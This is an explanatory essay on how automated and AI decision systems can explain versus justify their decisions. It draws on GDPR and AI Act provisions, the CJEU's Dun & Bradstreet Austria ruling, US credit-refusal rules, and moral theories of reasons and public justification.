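# Justifying actions under law and ethics: what makes an AI system's reasons adequate

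## How does justifying an action differ from explaining it?

To justify an action is to argue that it is acceptable under the norms or reasons that bear on it. To explain an action is to give an account of how and why it came about. Everyday speech doesn't separate the two, because people use "why" to ask for both. A driver who says she stopped because the light was red is both explaining and justifying the stop. If she stopped because her phone rang, and the light happened to be red, the phone explains the stop, but the justification is that the red light required it.

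The difference matters in practice because computer programs now make or recommend decisions in finance, health care and criminal justice. Hulstijn and van der Torre (2023), in *What should I do and why?*, note that people affected by such a decision can ask how the system derived it or what makes it right, and that these requests are related but distinct. They think the need for an answer is more pressing when the decision is a legal one or rests on social or ethical norms, and in some of these settings the law gives people a claim to reasons. Logicians use the term "deontic explanation" for an answer to why an obligation, permission or prohibition holds. Despite the name, it is mostly a justification, since it cites norms and reasons and may leave out what happened inside the machine.

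### A duty to erase data

A small case from data protection law contains most of what such an answer has to deal with. It comes from *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), a paper on software for building and testing formal theories of law and ethics, and a year earlier the same case appeared in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018). The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal data. The case has four parts:

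1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If the company has processed personal data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
3. If the company has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them, under its agreement with the customer.
4. The company has processed some of the customer's data unlawfully.

Only the first two statements come from the GDPR. The third is a term that a company and a customer might include in an agreement, and the fourth is an assumption about the facts. Unlawful processing is also only one of several grounds for erasure. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the statute, lists others, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection by the person concerned, or the company no longer needing the data for the purpose of the processing.

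Suppose the company runs a program that checks its records against these rules, and the program returns the verdict that the company must erase the data. The customer had relied on the agreement and would rather the company kept the data. She asks why the company has to erase it.

The first three statements are norms, meaning rules that make something obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Other norms classify things. Under the GDPR, for example, processing counts as lawful if the customer has consented to it for a specific purpose, or if it rests on certain other grounds. This norm imposes no duty by itself, but the duties in statements 2 and 3 depend on it. If the customer disputes the verdict, the answer may therefore also have to show that the processing was unlawful because none of the permitted grounds applied.

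Statement 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) defines as an obligation that arises only if someone has failed to fulfil a primary obligation. Statement 2 applies only because the company broke statement 1. Erasing the data does not cancel that breach, because statement 1 held all along. A customer who has received confirmation of the erasure can still complain about the processing. The second duty can even fall on somebody else. Under the AI Act, when a notified body (an organisation that assesses whether AI systems conform to the Act) violates its obligations, the new obligation belongs to the authority that oversees it.

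If a tax law required the company to keep its sales records, the duty to erase would give way for the records that law covers. The published case includes no such law, but exceptions of this kind are ordinary. *Model Driven Engineering for Data Protection and Privacy* (2020), which recasts the GDPR as a model for software engineers, lists a legal obligation among the grounds for keeping data, along with freedom of expression, the public interest, archiving and the defence of legal claims. The duty to erase is therefore defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but is open to exceptions. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues report in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (2023), the record of a computer-science seminar at Dagstuhl, that many specialists think of norms in general this way.

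An exception is easy to mistake for a violation because in both cases someone does not do what a rule requires. The company violated statement 1 when it processed the data unlawfully; the statement stayed in force, and the company was in the wrong. Keeping invoices because a tax law requires it is an exception, so nobody is in the wrong. The agreement in statement 3 does not apply because its condition, lawful processing, is not met; it is neither broken nor overridden by a stronger norm. The customer needs to know which of these has happened to decide what to do next. She might complain about a violation, but if there is an exception, she would do better to ask whether it covers her records. For the agreement to apply, she would have to show that the processing was lawful after all.

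Exceptions also make the answer provisional. The four statements support erasure, but together with the tax law they support keeping some of the data, even though none of the four has turned out to be false. This can't happen in a mathematical proof, where an extra premise never takes away a conclusion. A program that has never looked for a retention law can give the customer a tidy argument for erasure that one more fact would overturn.

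There is one more complication, which lies in the question. "Why must the company erase the data?" may mean "why erase them rather than keep them?", and then an answer that recites statement 2 and stays silent about the agreement has missed the point. Questions of the form "why this rather than that?" are contrastive. Ciabattoni and colleagues' seminar discussed several of them, and each has a counterpart in the erasure case:

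- *Why this action rather than another?* The company must erase rather than keep because the agreement covers only lawfully processed data.
- *Why this person rather than another?* The duty falls on the company because the GDPR places it on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must also make a reasonable effort to get copies elsewhere on the internet erased.
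- *Why is this allowed despite a fact or norm that seems to stand against it?* The company may keep the invoices despite the unlawful processing because of the tax law.
- *Why does one body of norms forbid what another allows?* If a company abroad could lawfully keep the same data, the answer has to compare two legal systems, and no statement on the list above is enough for that.

In a talk at the seminar, Hulstijn and van der Torre treated a why-question as a request for reasons relative to some system of norms, much as a who-question is a request for persons. They based their analysis on an analogy between answering a question, resolving a moral dilemma and choosing an action, since in each case someone has to settle on one of a set of alternatives.

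### Explanation, explication and justification

Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers use the word "explanation" differently, and a working group of nine researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar tried to sort out the vocabulary. Most of them found it helpful to start with three notions. *Explanation* describes how a system reached a decision from a given input, and what the motive or cause was. For the erasure program, an explanation might be that the empty consent field in the customer's record triggered the deletion rule. *Explication* aims to make a user understand how the system behaves, for example by telling customers that the program goes through all records and flags those without a legal ground. *Justification* means finding an argument that the decision is reasonable or normatively acceptable, and statements 2 and 4 supply one in the erasure case. The group saw explanation as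 important for detecting bias. It described justifications as post-hoc, meaning that they come after the decision, and people disagree about whether an affected person should be content with that.

Those characterisations were preliminary, and the group recorded substantial disagreement about how to define each notion exactly. The relation between the two is also unsettled. Antonino Rotolo, a legal theorist at the University of Bologna and a member of the group, pointed out in a talk that legal theory has traditionally put justification at the centre. On that view, an explanation of a legal decision need not justify it, but a justification usually does explain it. The second claim seems right for a conscientious judge who publishes the argument that persuaded her, but less obviously right for a program in which one component reaches the verdict and another writes up the reasons.

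Some members of the group suspected that distinguishing the tasks called "explanation in AI" would be more useful than continuing to look for satisfactory definitions. Their toy example was a system that predicts from a description of a patient whether the patient will be alive in five years. One task is to *extract the mechanism* that leads from the description to the prediction. Designers do this work, which is possible only if the system is interpretable, and the result depends on who does it. For example, a designer who knows the formal theory of argumentation better than case-based reasoning might restate a case-based system in that theory's terms. A patient would get very little out of the restatement. *Making the mechanism accessible* to her is a separate task, which may involve picking out the relevant arguments and putting them into ordinary language.

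Neither task settles whether anyone should accept the system's output. To find that out, someone can *compare the mechanism with other mechanisms*. In the medical example, this means comparing the answer to "why did the system predict survival?" with the answer to "why is it reasonable to expect survival?" If the system is a black box, whose inner workings nobody can follow, the first question has no answer, and an answer to the second serves as a post-hoc justification of the prediction. The last task, where norms are involved, is *extracting a normative justification*, which the group described as verifying that the system reached its decision without violating the relevant norms.

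This last description requires more than the group's own definition of justification. An argument that a decision is acceptable can succeed regardless of how the system reached it, but checking that the system violated no norm in reaching it requires some knowledge of the process. Suppose the erasure program examined only the records of customers with foreign surnames. Each erasure might be exactly what the GDPR requires, yet the company would still have broken a norm against discrimination. Justifying each erasure would not reveal this, which is presumably why the group tied bias detection to explanation.

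### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action draw the same distinction between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration that, from the agent's point of view, moved her to act, whether or not it was a good one. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, even if it moved no one. According to *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), a good explanation must supply motivating reasons, while a good justification needs only normative reasons.

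In the erasure case, suppose an employee deletes the customer's data because the server is full. "We needed the space" explains the deletion but doesn't justify it, since a shortage of space would have been just as good a reason to delete data that the agreement obliged the company to keep. "We had processed your data unlawfully, and the law requires us to erase such data" justifies the same deletion, but it isn't why the employee deleted the data.

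The motive can still matter to someone checking the justification. If the company deleted the data because it feared that the customer would use them in court, this suggests that a ground for keeping them, the defence of legal claims, may have applied. The argument from statements 2 and 4 looks complete until somebody asks about this exception, and knowing the motive can prompt that question.

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors in the right way, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule, and a patient who loses out can have a full and true account of why, but nobody could defend it. Understanding it would reduce people's trust in the algorithm. Their example of the reverse is paracetamol, which doctors prescribe with good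 reason although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

The paracetamol example is less persuasive than the sports car example. A doctor who prescribes the drug knows why she is prescribing it, even if she can't explain the chemistry. Her reason is that trials have measured the drug's effect on pain. No trial can measure whether a company has a duty to erase, so a verdict about that duty has to be supported by an argument from norms and facts. A system that is right about duties but can't produce the argument would therefore have less support than the drug does. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, include a similar requirement in their definition of a justifiable algorithm, which is one that can provide an understanding of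 why its decision is correct. They rank justifiability above transparency.

Normative reasons can also conflict. Another working group at Dagstuhl sketched a simple model of how they combine. For a given person and issue, the model picks out the features of the situation that serve as reasons, marks each as counting for the action, against it or neither way, and derives from these marks whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or indifferent. In the erasure case, the unlawful processing counts for erasure and the tax law counts against it. The agreement is harder to fit into the model because it counts as a reason only if it is lawful, and the group noted that its model could not yet represent conditions, or choices among more than two options. Some considerations that people raise should not be weighed at all. Second-order reasons are reasons for or against treating something else as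 a reason, and the negative kind was crucial to Joseph Raz's theory of practical reasoning. On a reading like Raz's, the duty to erase might exclude the company's hope of selling more to the customer from consideration, however large the profit.

### Do people notice the difference?

An experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested how people respond to explanations and justifications of an AI system's decision on a job applicant. One group read a discriminatory explanation, one read a justification based on the applicant's experience, and one read no explanation. The reported statistics imply 209 participants. Both groups given a reason rated the system as more explainable than the group given none, and it made no difference whether the reason was discriminatory. The condition accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in these ratings (partial eta squared 0.19). Participants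 rated the decision as more unfair after the discriminatory explanation than after the justification or no explanation, and the condition accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in fairness ratings.

So people can regard a system as explainable and still condemn its decision, as the distinction between explaining and justifying would suggest. The result is modest, because the researchers ran these comparisons to check that their scenarios worked before studying blame, their main subject. They also made the bad reason as blatant as possible, and they note that a real employer, fearing prosecution, would not admit to gender discrimination.

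An employer with something to hide would talk about its aims instead, and this may well work, because people who recoil from a bad reason when they see it can apparently miss it when they are given a good purpose. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), a working paper based on a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments, compared giving customers mechanistic explanations, of how an algorithm decides, with giving them teleological ones, of what the decision is for. Participants perceived the teleological explanations as fair even when an algorithm with a fair goal used an unfair mechanism.

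The kind of answer also matters with robots. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), participants judged exchanges in which a human asks a robot a contrastive question, why it did not leave a store while holding everything, and then asks which rules that would have broken and how that would have been worse. They found the system's own answers more intelligible than two comparison versions (partial eta squared 0.25). The version also affected how far they trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way, though less strongly (0.12). These ratings measure how an answer comes across, and given the working paper's result, it would be rash to treat them as evidence that the reasons were good.

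Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, offer a reason why people bring such expectations to software. People readily see purpose in anything that appears to act with a goal, even moving geometric shapes, and they take even a decision system that is not very humanlike to embody the intentions and values of the institution that runs it. Someone who asks such a system "why?" is in effect asking the institution to justify its decision. Kolářová and Schmude argue that a person who wants to contest a decision needs access to its rationale as well as to the workings of the system. The customer in the erasure case could study the program's code and still not know whether the company had any right to her data.

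## What does the law require of the reasons for a decision?

*Argumentation and explanation in the law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) derives the need to justify legal decisions from the state's power to impose them by force. On its account, decision-makers must state the reasons for the outcome and explain why those reasons prevailed over the reasons against it. Legal theorists such as Robert Alexy divide this task into two parts. *Internal justification* shows that the conclusion follows from the stated rule and facts. *External justification* defends the choice of the rule, the reading of its words and the finding of the facts.

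### A short decision taken apart

Suppose a council refuses a heating grant to a woman who lives with her daughter. The whole decision reads:

1. A household may claim the heating grant if, and only if, it includes a dependent child.
2. A child is a person under eighteen.
3. The applicant lives with her daughter, who is nineteen, and with nobody else.
4. The council therefore refuses the grant.

The internal justification is sound, because if the first three statements are true, the household includes no child and cannot claim. Checking this is mechanical, but it can reveal mistakes. If the council had written only that households with a dependent child may claim, the refusal would not follow, because other households might also qualify. The refusal depends on the words "only if", and a council that writes out its full argument will notice that it must find those words in the regulation.

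The applicant is more likely to dispute a premise than the logic. She might say that the regulation changed in January and that the older version governs her application, which she made in December. She might say that "child" includes a student whom a parent still supports, or that the register has her daughter's date of birth wrong. The council needs external justification to answer each of these objections. To defend its reading of "child", it could cite a definition in the statute under which it made the regulation. That answer relies on the premise that words in a regulation mean what they mean in the parent statute, and the applicant can ask the council to defend that premise too.

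The questions eventually end because a legal justification can stop at the law in force. Alexy, whom Rotolo and Sartor quote, held that a legal justification has to show that a decision is rationally justifiable within the valid legal order, not that it is absolutely rational. So the council need not prove that reserving a grant for families with children is good policy.

Computer programs are good at the internal part. A program given the first three statements will refuse the grant every time and can print each step. But the printout will look just as convincing if the date of birth is wrong.

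### The argument and the route to the decision

The argument that supports a judgment can differ considerably from how the judge reached it. Lawyers call the process of reaching a judgment "discovery", and it includes hunches, tacit expertise and wrong turns. Rotolo and Sartor say that justification usually comes afterwards and uses selected material from discovery to persuade the parties and the public. Justification can also change the decision, since a judge who cannot construct a convincing argument for the outcome she first favoured may have to give it up. Rotolo and Sartor deny that a description of discovery could replace the justification. Much of what goes on in a judge's mind is unconscious, so nobody can describe it, and much of the rest is irrelevant to whether the decision is right.

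In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The majority justified the decision with doctrines about how to interpret the constitution and how power is divided between the states and the federal government. A *causal explanation* of the decision might instead be the judges' politics and religious convictions. A *rational reconstruction* sets out the legal reasons as the majority saw them, and someone who thinks the decision was wrong can still write one.

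Rotolo and Sartor call a decision justified for an agent if prevailing reasons support it given that agent's beliefs and attitudes. They call it rationally explained if prevailing reasons support it given the beliefs and attitudes of the person who made it. The same argument can therefore be a justification when the majority puts it forward and a rational explanation when a critic does.

This helps explain why Rotolo said at the Dagstuhl seminar that a justification usually explains the decision as well. It is less helpful to the person who receives the decision, because a company will nearly always find that prevailing reasons support what it did, given its own beliefs. The recipient wants to know whether a court would agree, so the court's outlook is the one that matters in a legal dispute.

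Software complicates the relation between discovery and justification. When a system reasons from stored rules, its justification can reuse the inferences that produced the outcome. With an opaque machine-learning system, according to Rotolo and Sartor, someone has to construct a separate argument that mimics what the system did. That argument may be clear and legally respectable yet fail to match the actual calculation. A similar mismatch arose in a dispute over a phone contract.

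### A phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

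The firm that scored CK told her only the score and that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at the score. The court said the firm should at least have given adequate reasons for being unable to say more.

That ruling became final, but the firm disclosed nothing further, and when CK applied to the city of Vienna for enforcement, the city replied that the firm had done enough. She challenged that reply in court. The Vienna administrative court now had to work out what exactly the firm owed her, and appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

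- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the firm gave CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which the firm gives different data the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to supply the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's information. She had good reason to check it, because what the firm had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

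The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and two of its provisions mattered most. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. (In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the Court had held that computing a score can itself be such a decision if another firm draws strongly on it. That is why a scoring firm can owe the explanation even though it was the phone operator that turned CK away.)

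The other provision, Article 15(1)(h), entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing. It does not use the word "explanation". Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding, and for years lawyers disputed whether the right existed. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, acknowledged that no single provision was labelled a right to explanation but argued that the right existed. The Court of Justice has now agreed, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

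### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. It chose this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text uses "logic", while the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It did not define the two terms further, but it cited official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to explain the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they relied on. For CK, the procedure would presumably include which data the firm used and how it combined them, and the principles would include what it treated as signs of a bad payer.

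The word "actually" matters just as much. The calculation with equal weighting had given her a good score, but the phone operator had refused her because of a bad one. If the Vienna court confirms that the results differed, the firm must explain the difference and say how it obtained the bad score. A clear explanation of the good score alone would not meet this duty.

The firm also cannot meet this requirement by handing over the algorithm. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. This follows from the purpose of the right, which is to let people use Article 22(3), because someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest it. However complex the system is, the firm must describe the process so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release,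 *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the firm used them.

The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose the firm told her that she would have passed with the same record at a different address. She would learn that her address had counted against her, and she could correct it if it was wrong, or object that it is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. Rotolo and Sartor similarly allow a fact to count as an explanation of a legal conclusion if the outcome would have been the opposite without it.

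Such an answer has limits, though. CK might also have passed if she had been ten years older, and a firm can choose to mention the change least likely to cause trouble. The answer also doesn't explain why a person's address should count at all. These limits may be why the Court said only that the Vienna court *could* find this kind of information sufficient.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court requires it to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a national legislature may not decide the result in advance.

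The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself, warning that otherwise a company could supply false information. The Court answered this question less fully. A person can use her general right of access to check that the data about her are correct, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to rerun the calculation. If the evidence includes trade secrets or other people's scores, she may have to rely on an authority or a judge to inspect it for her.

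### Duties in the AI Act and in public administration

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a bank clerk considers a score before refusing a loan. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers such cases. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so in a case like CK's the GDPR would come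 first.

It is not entirely clear whether people can already rely on Article 86. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties concerning high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes the same scope in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus probably did not postpone it, and it probably took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026.

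However, the Omnibus also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could answer that the list in Annex III already exists and that Article 86 refers to it. The applicant's reading fits better with leaving Article 86 on its original date, but a court may have to decide.

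Public bodies have owed reasons for much longer, whether or not they use a computer. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. EU courts expect those reasons to be clear enough for the person affected to see why the institution acted and for a judge to review the decision. National law governs national authorities. In Germany, for example, section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires a written decision to state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to make it. The section allows exceptions, including one for decisions issued with automatic equipment where the circumstances do not call for reasons.

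This duty differs from the one in CK's case because it requires legal grounds. A public authority may act only where the law empowers it, so its reasons must connect the facts to a rule, as the council's refusal of the heating grant did. A phone operator can ordinarily turn a customer away without citing any rule. The GDPR entitles the customer to an explanation of what happened to her data, but not to a justification of the refusal.

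### Credit refusals in the United States

American law on refusals of credit starts instead with the individual outcome. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant can obtain a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. However, the official commentary on the regulation has allowed lenders to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. CK would have received a more specific answer under these rules than the one Dun & Bradstreet gave her, but it could have been much shorter than the explanation the Court of Justice requires.

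Articles on AI and credit often cite *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which is no longer in force. The circular, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, said that lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit when they use a model too complex to provide them. The CFPB's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the notice did not question the content of any of them. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation, which the withdrawal of a circular cannot repeal, but lenders and applicants have lost the agency's statement of how it applies to complex models.

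### Does an explanation show that the decision was lawful?

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet gives CK a perfect explanation, and she learns that the firm marked her down for her address because people in her district had often failed to pay. She still wouldn't know whether the firm was allowed to do this.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, base a general objection on this gap. They ask the reader to imagine waking up paralysed after a car crash and finding an investigator's report that describes the forces on the wheel and the breaking molecules in the side of the car. The report may be true, but the victim wants the manufacturer to say why the wheel came off a month after it serviced the car. Gillis and Simons think that explaining a machine-learning model to the people affected by its decisions often answers them at the same wrong level. They imagine Facebook offering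 a tool that shows users how their news feed would change if they were female or lived in California. Users might be satisfied, even though Facebook would not have defended its choice to rank posts by engagement.

Gillis and Simons argue that an institution should justify the choices it made before applying the model to anyone: what the model should predict, which data it should learn from and which features it should take into account. They want institutions to defend these choices mainly to regulators who can impose sanctions, because an individual may not understand the information she receives, recognise a violation of her rights or act on it if she does. Discrimination is also often visible only when someone compares many decisions.

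Accountability is broader than lawfulness, because a company might have to answer for a choice that broke no law. On the narrower legal point, *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, argues that explaining an automated decision to someone is not enough. The GDPR also obliges the company to demonstrate that it complied with the law. To do so, the company has to show that the correlations in its algorithm are meaningful and do not discriminate.

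The objection is right that an explanation does not establish lawfulness. An explanation under Article 15(1)(h) supplies something like the third statement in the heating-grant decision, the facts. CK still needs a rule on what a firm may do with such data, and an argument that the firm broke it. But she cannot use the rule without the facts. If the law forbids scoring people by ethnic origin, she can invoke that prohibition only once she has some idea that the firm used her place of birth. The judgment of the Court of Justice implies this reply, that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision *before* they contest it.

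Gillis and Simons accept part of this, since they write that accountability requires justification and that justification requires explanation. It is still disputed whether explanations to individuals achieve much in practice, and CK's case offers evidence for both sides. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg, longer than most people would pursue a case over a contract worth €10 a month. The judgment sent the case back to Vienna without deciding whether the firm had treated her lawfully.

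Yet her request for an explanation brought in the data protection authority, several courts and an expert, and exposed the contradiction between the two assessments. The comparison scores that the expert asked for are a modest version of the aggregate evidence that Gillis and Simons want regulators to have. Under the Court's ruling, the firm cannot withhold such records from an authority or a court merely because they contain other people's data.

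## What does ethics require of a justification?

Citing the law in force can be enough to justify an action legally, but not morally. The council that refused the heating grant only had to show that its regulation reserved the grant for households with a dependent child. If the applicant asks whether it is right to leave her and her daughter without help, citing the regulation doesn't answer her, because her question is about the regulation itself.

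Moral philosophers disagree about what would count as an adequate answer to her. Some think the council must show that the reasons for refusing outweigh the reasons against. Others think it must give reasons that she and everyone else affected could accept, or at least could not reasonably reject. A more practical view is that the council owes her reasons because she needs them to plan, to object and to hold officials to account. Someone can hold all three views, but an answer that satisfies one may fail another.

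### Weighing reasons

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. Suppose that the restaurant is also very good. The model of reasons from the Dagstuhl seminar, as Ciabattoni and colleagues record it, uses three functions to determine whether the person should go to lunch. The first, *f*, picks out the person's reasons, which are the promise, the food and the relative's need. It would leave out the promise for someone who hadn't made one. The second, *n*, marks the promise and the food with a plus and the relative's need with a minus. The third, *d*, turns these marks into a verdict on going to lunch.

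The group described what kind of function *d* is but did not choose one. The simplest would count the marks, but then the two pluses outnumber the one minus, and Ana must go to lunch despite her relative's need. The group therefore suggested that numbers could replace the marks. If the promise counts 3, the food 1 and the relative's need −6, the total is −2, and going to lunch is forbidden.

A justification in this form shows the friend where he can disagree. He might say that the relative is well, or that Ana has given the promise too little weight. But the numbers are invented, because nobody has a scale for promises. A program that printed "−2" would make an opinion about weights look like a measurement.

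Reasons can be ranked instead of being assigned numbers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a design for software agents that learn by trial and error, uses default logic, a formal system for rules that can be overridden. A "fixed priority default theory" consists of ordinary propositions, default rules and an order of priority among those rules. Ana might have a rule about keeping promises and a higher-ranked one about helping relatives, which prevails when the two conflict. With fixed priorities, the ranking is the same in every context. With variable priorities, reasons also determine the ranking, so the urgency of today's need can put the relative first without settling what Ana should do next week. Her justification then has to include the reason for the ranking. The order may also leave two rules unranked, and then it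 doesn't settle a conflict between them.

### Reasons that should not count

Now suppose the relative is fine, but someone offers Ana a ticket to a concert that afternoon, which counts −5. The total is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so by this method she should break her promise. Most people would say she has misunderstood what promising is. Giving the promise more weight would fix this case, but a better concert could still outweigh it, and a weight large enough to outweigh every concert might also keep her from helping a relative in need.

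Joseph Raz answered that some obligations are "protected reasons". As Heuer explains, a protected reason combines an ordinary reason for an action with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason *not to act for* reasons of a certain kind. Ana's promise gives her a reason to go to lunch and also a reason not to act on the prospect of a better afternoon. With the concert excluded, the total is 4 and she goes. A lunch promise does not exclude a relative's urgent need, so that need still counts and can defeat the promise. An obligation can therefore bind someone without being a particularly strong reason.

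Excluding a reason is different from cancelling it. If the band calls off the concert, Ana no longer has any reason to go. If her promise excludes her reason for going, that reason remains valid, and she can sensibly be sorry to miss the concert. Aleks Knoks argued in a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar that John Horty's earlier treatment of exclusion in default logic does not capture this difference.

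Daniel Whiting objects to exclusionary reasons on the grounds that people cannot choose which reasons they act for. Noam Gur objects that it is unreasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. It is easy to share Gur's doubt if we replace the concert with a job interview that Ana has wanted for years.

Institutions still need to exclude some information from their decisions. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, points out that a criminal verdict may rest only on admissible evidence, although other things also bear on whether the verdict is true. Similarly, he thinks a person's browsing history plausibly shouldn't affect her credit rating, and he doesn't make this depend on whether it predicts repayment. A machine-learning model will use any pattern in its data that improves its predictions, unless someone prevents it. To justify the model's output,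 a lender therefore has to show what information the model left out as well as what it used.

### Reasons that others could accept

A total also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose a council could save every resident a few minutes a year by closing the counter that serves people without internet access. In a large enough city, the minutes saved would add up to more than the hardship of the few who could no longer apply for help, but those few could still say that nobody has justified the closure to *them*.

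This complaint matters under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which requires a policy to be justifiable to each person, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this idea to test a proposed right. She first identifies the reasonable complaints people would have without the right and what would meet them, then the complaints they would have if the right were in force. People can't reasonably reject a policy just because they lose out under it. Residents who lose a few minutes because the counter stays open have a complaint, but it is much smaller than that of someone who can't apply for a heating grant.

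John Rawls's idea of public reason restricts the kinds of reasons a government may use. Imagine the council limits the grant to married couples because its leader's religion condemns living together unmarried. The council exercises power over people of many faiths and none, so on Rawls's view it owes them reasons they could all reasonably accept, even if the religion is true and the balance of reasons therefore favours the rule. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this standard to the reasons organisations give for the outputs of their automated systems.

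A designer could carry out either test alone, by imagining what people might say. Jürgen Habermas thought this was incomplete. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that he distinguished "monological" justification, which a person works out alone and addresses to nobody in particular, from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. Following Habermas and Rainer Forst, they hold that someone who justifies a controversial choice must take responsibility for it, state her reasons and let others challenge them.

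The Australian "Robodebt" scandal suggests that someone reasoning alone can miss facts that the people affected would know. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government used a system that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned 26,000 dollars between January and June, and claimed benefits only after the work ran out, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of her claim. A designer who imagined a claimant with a steady salary would have found nothing wrong with the method, but the fruit picker could have quickly explained the error. Vredenburgh makes the general point that people are often the best judges of their own interests.

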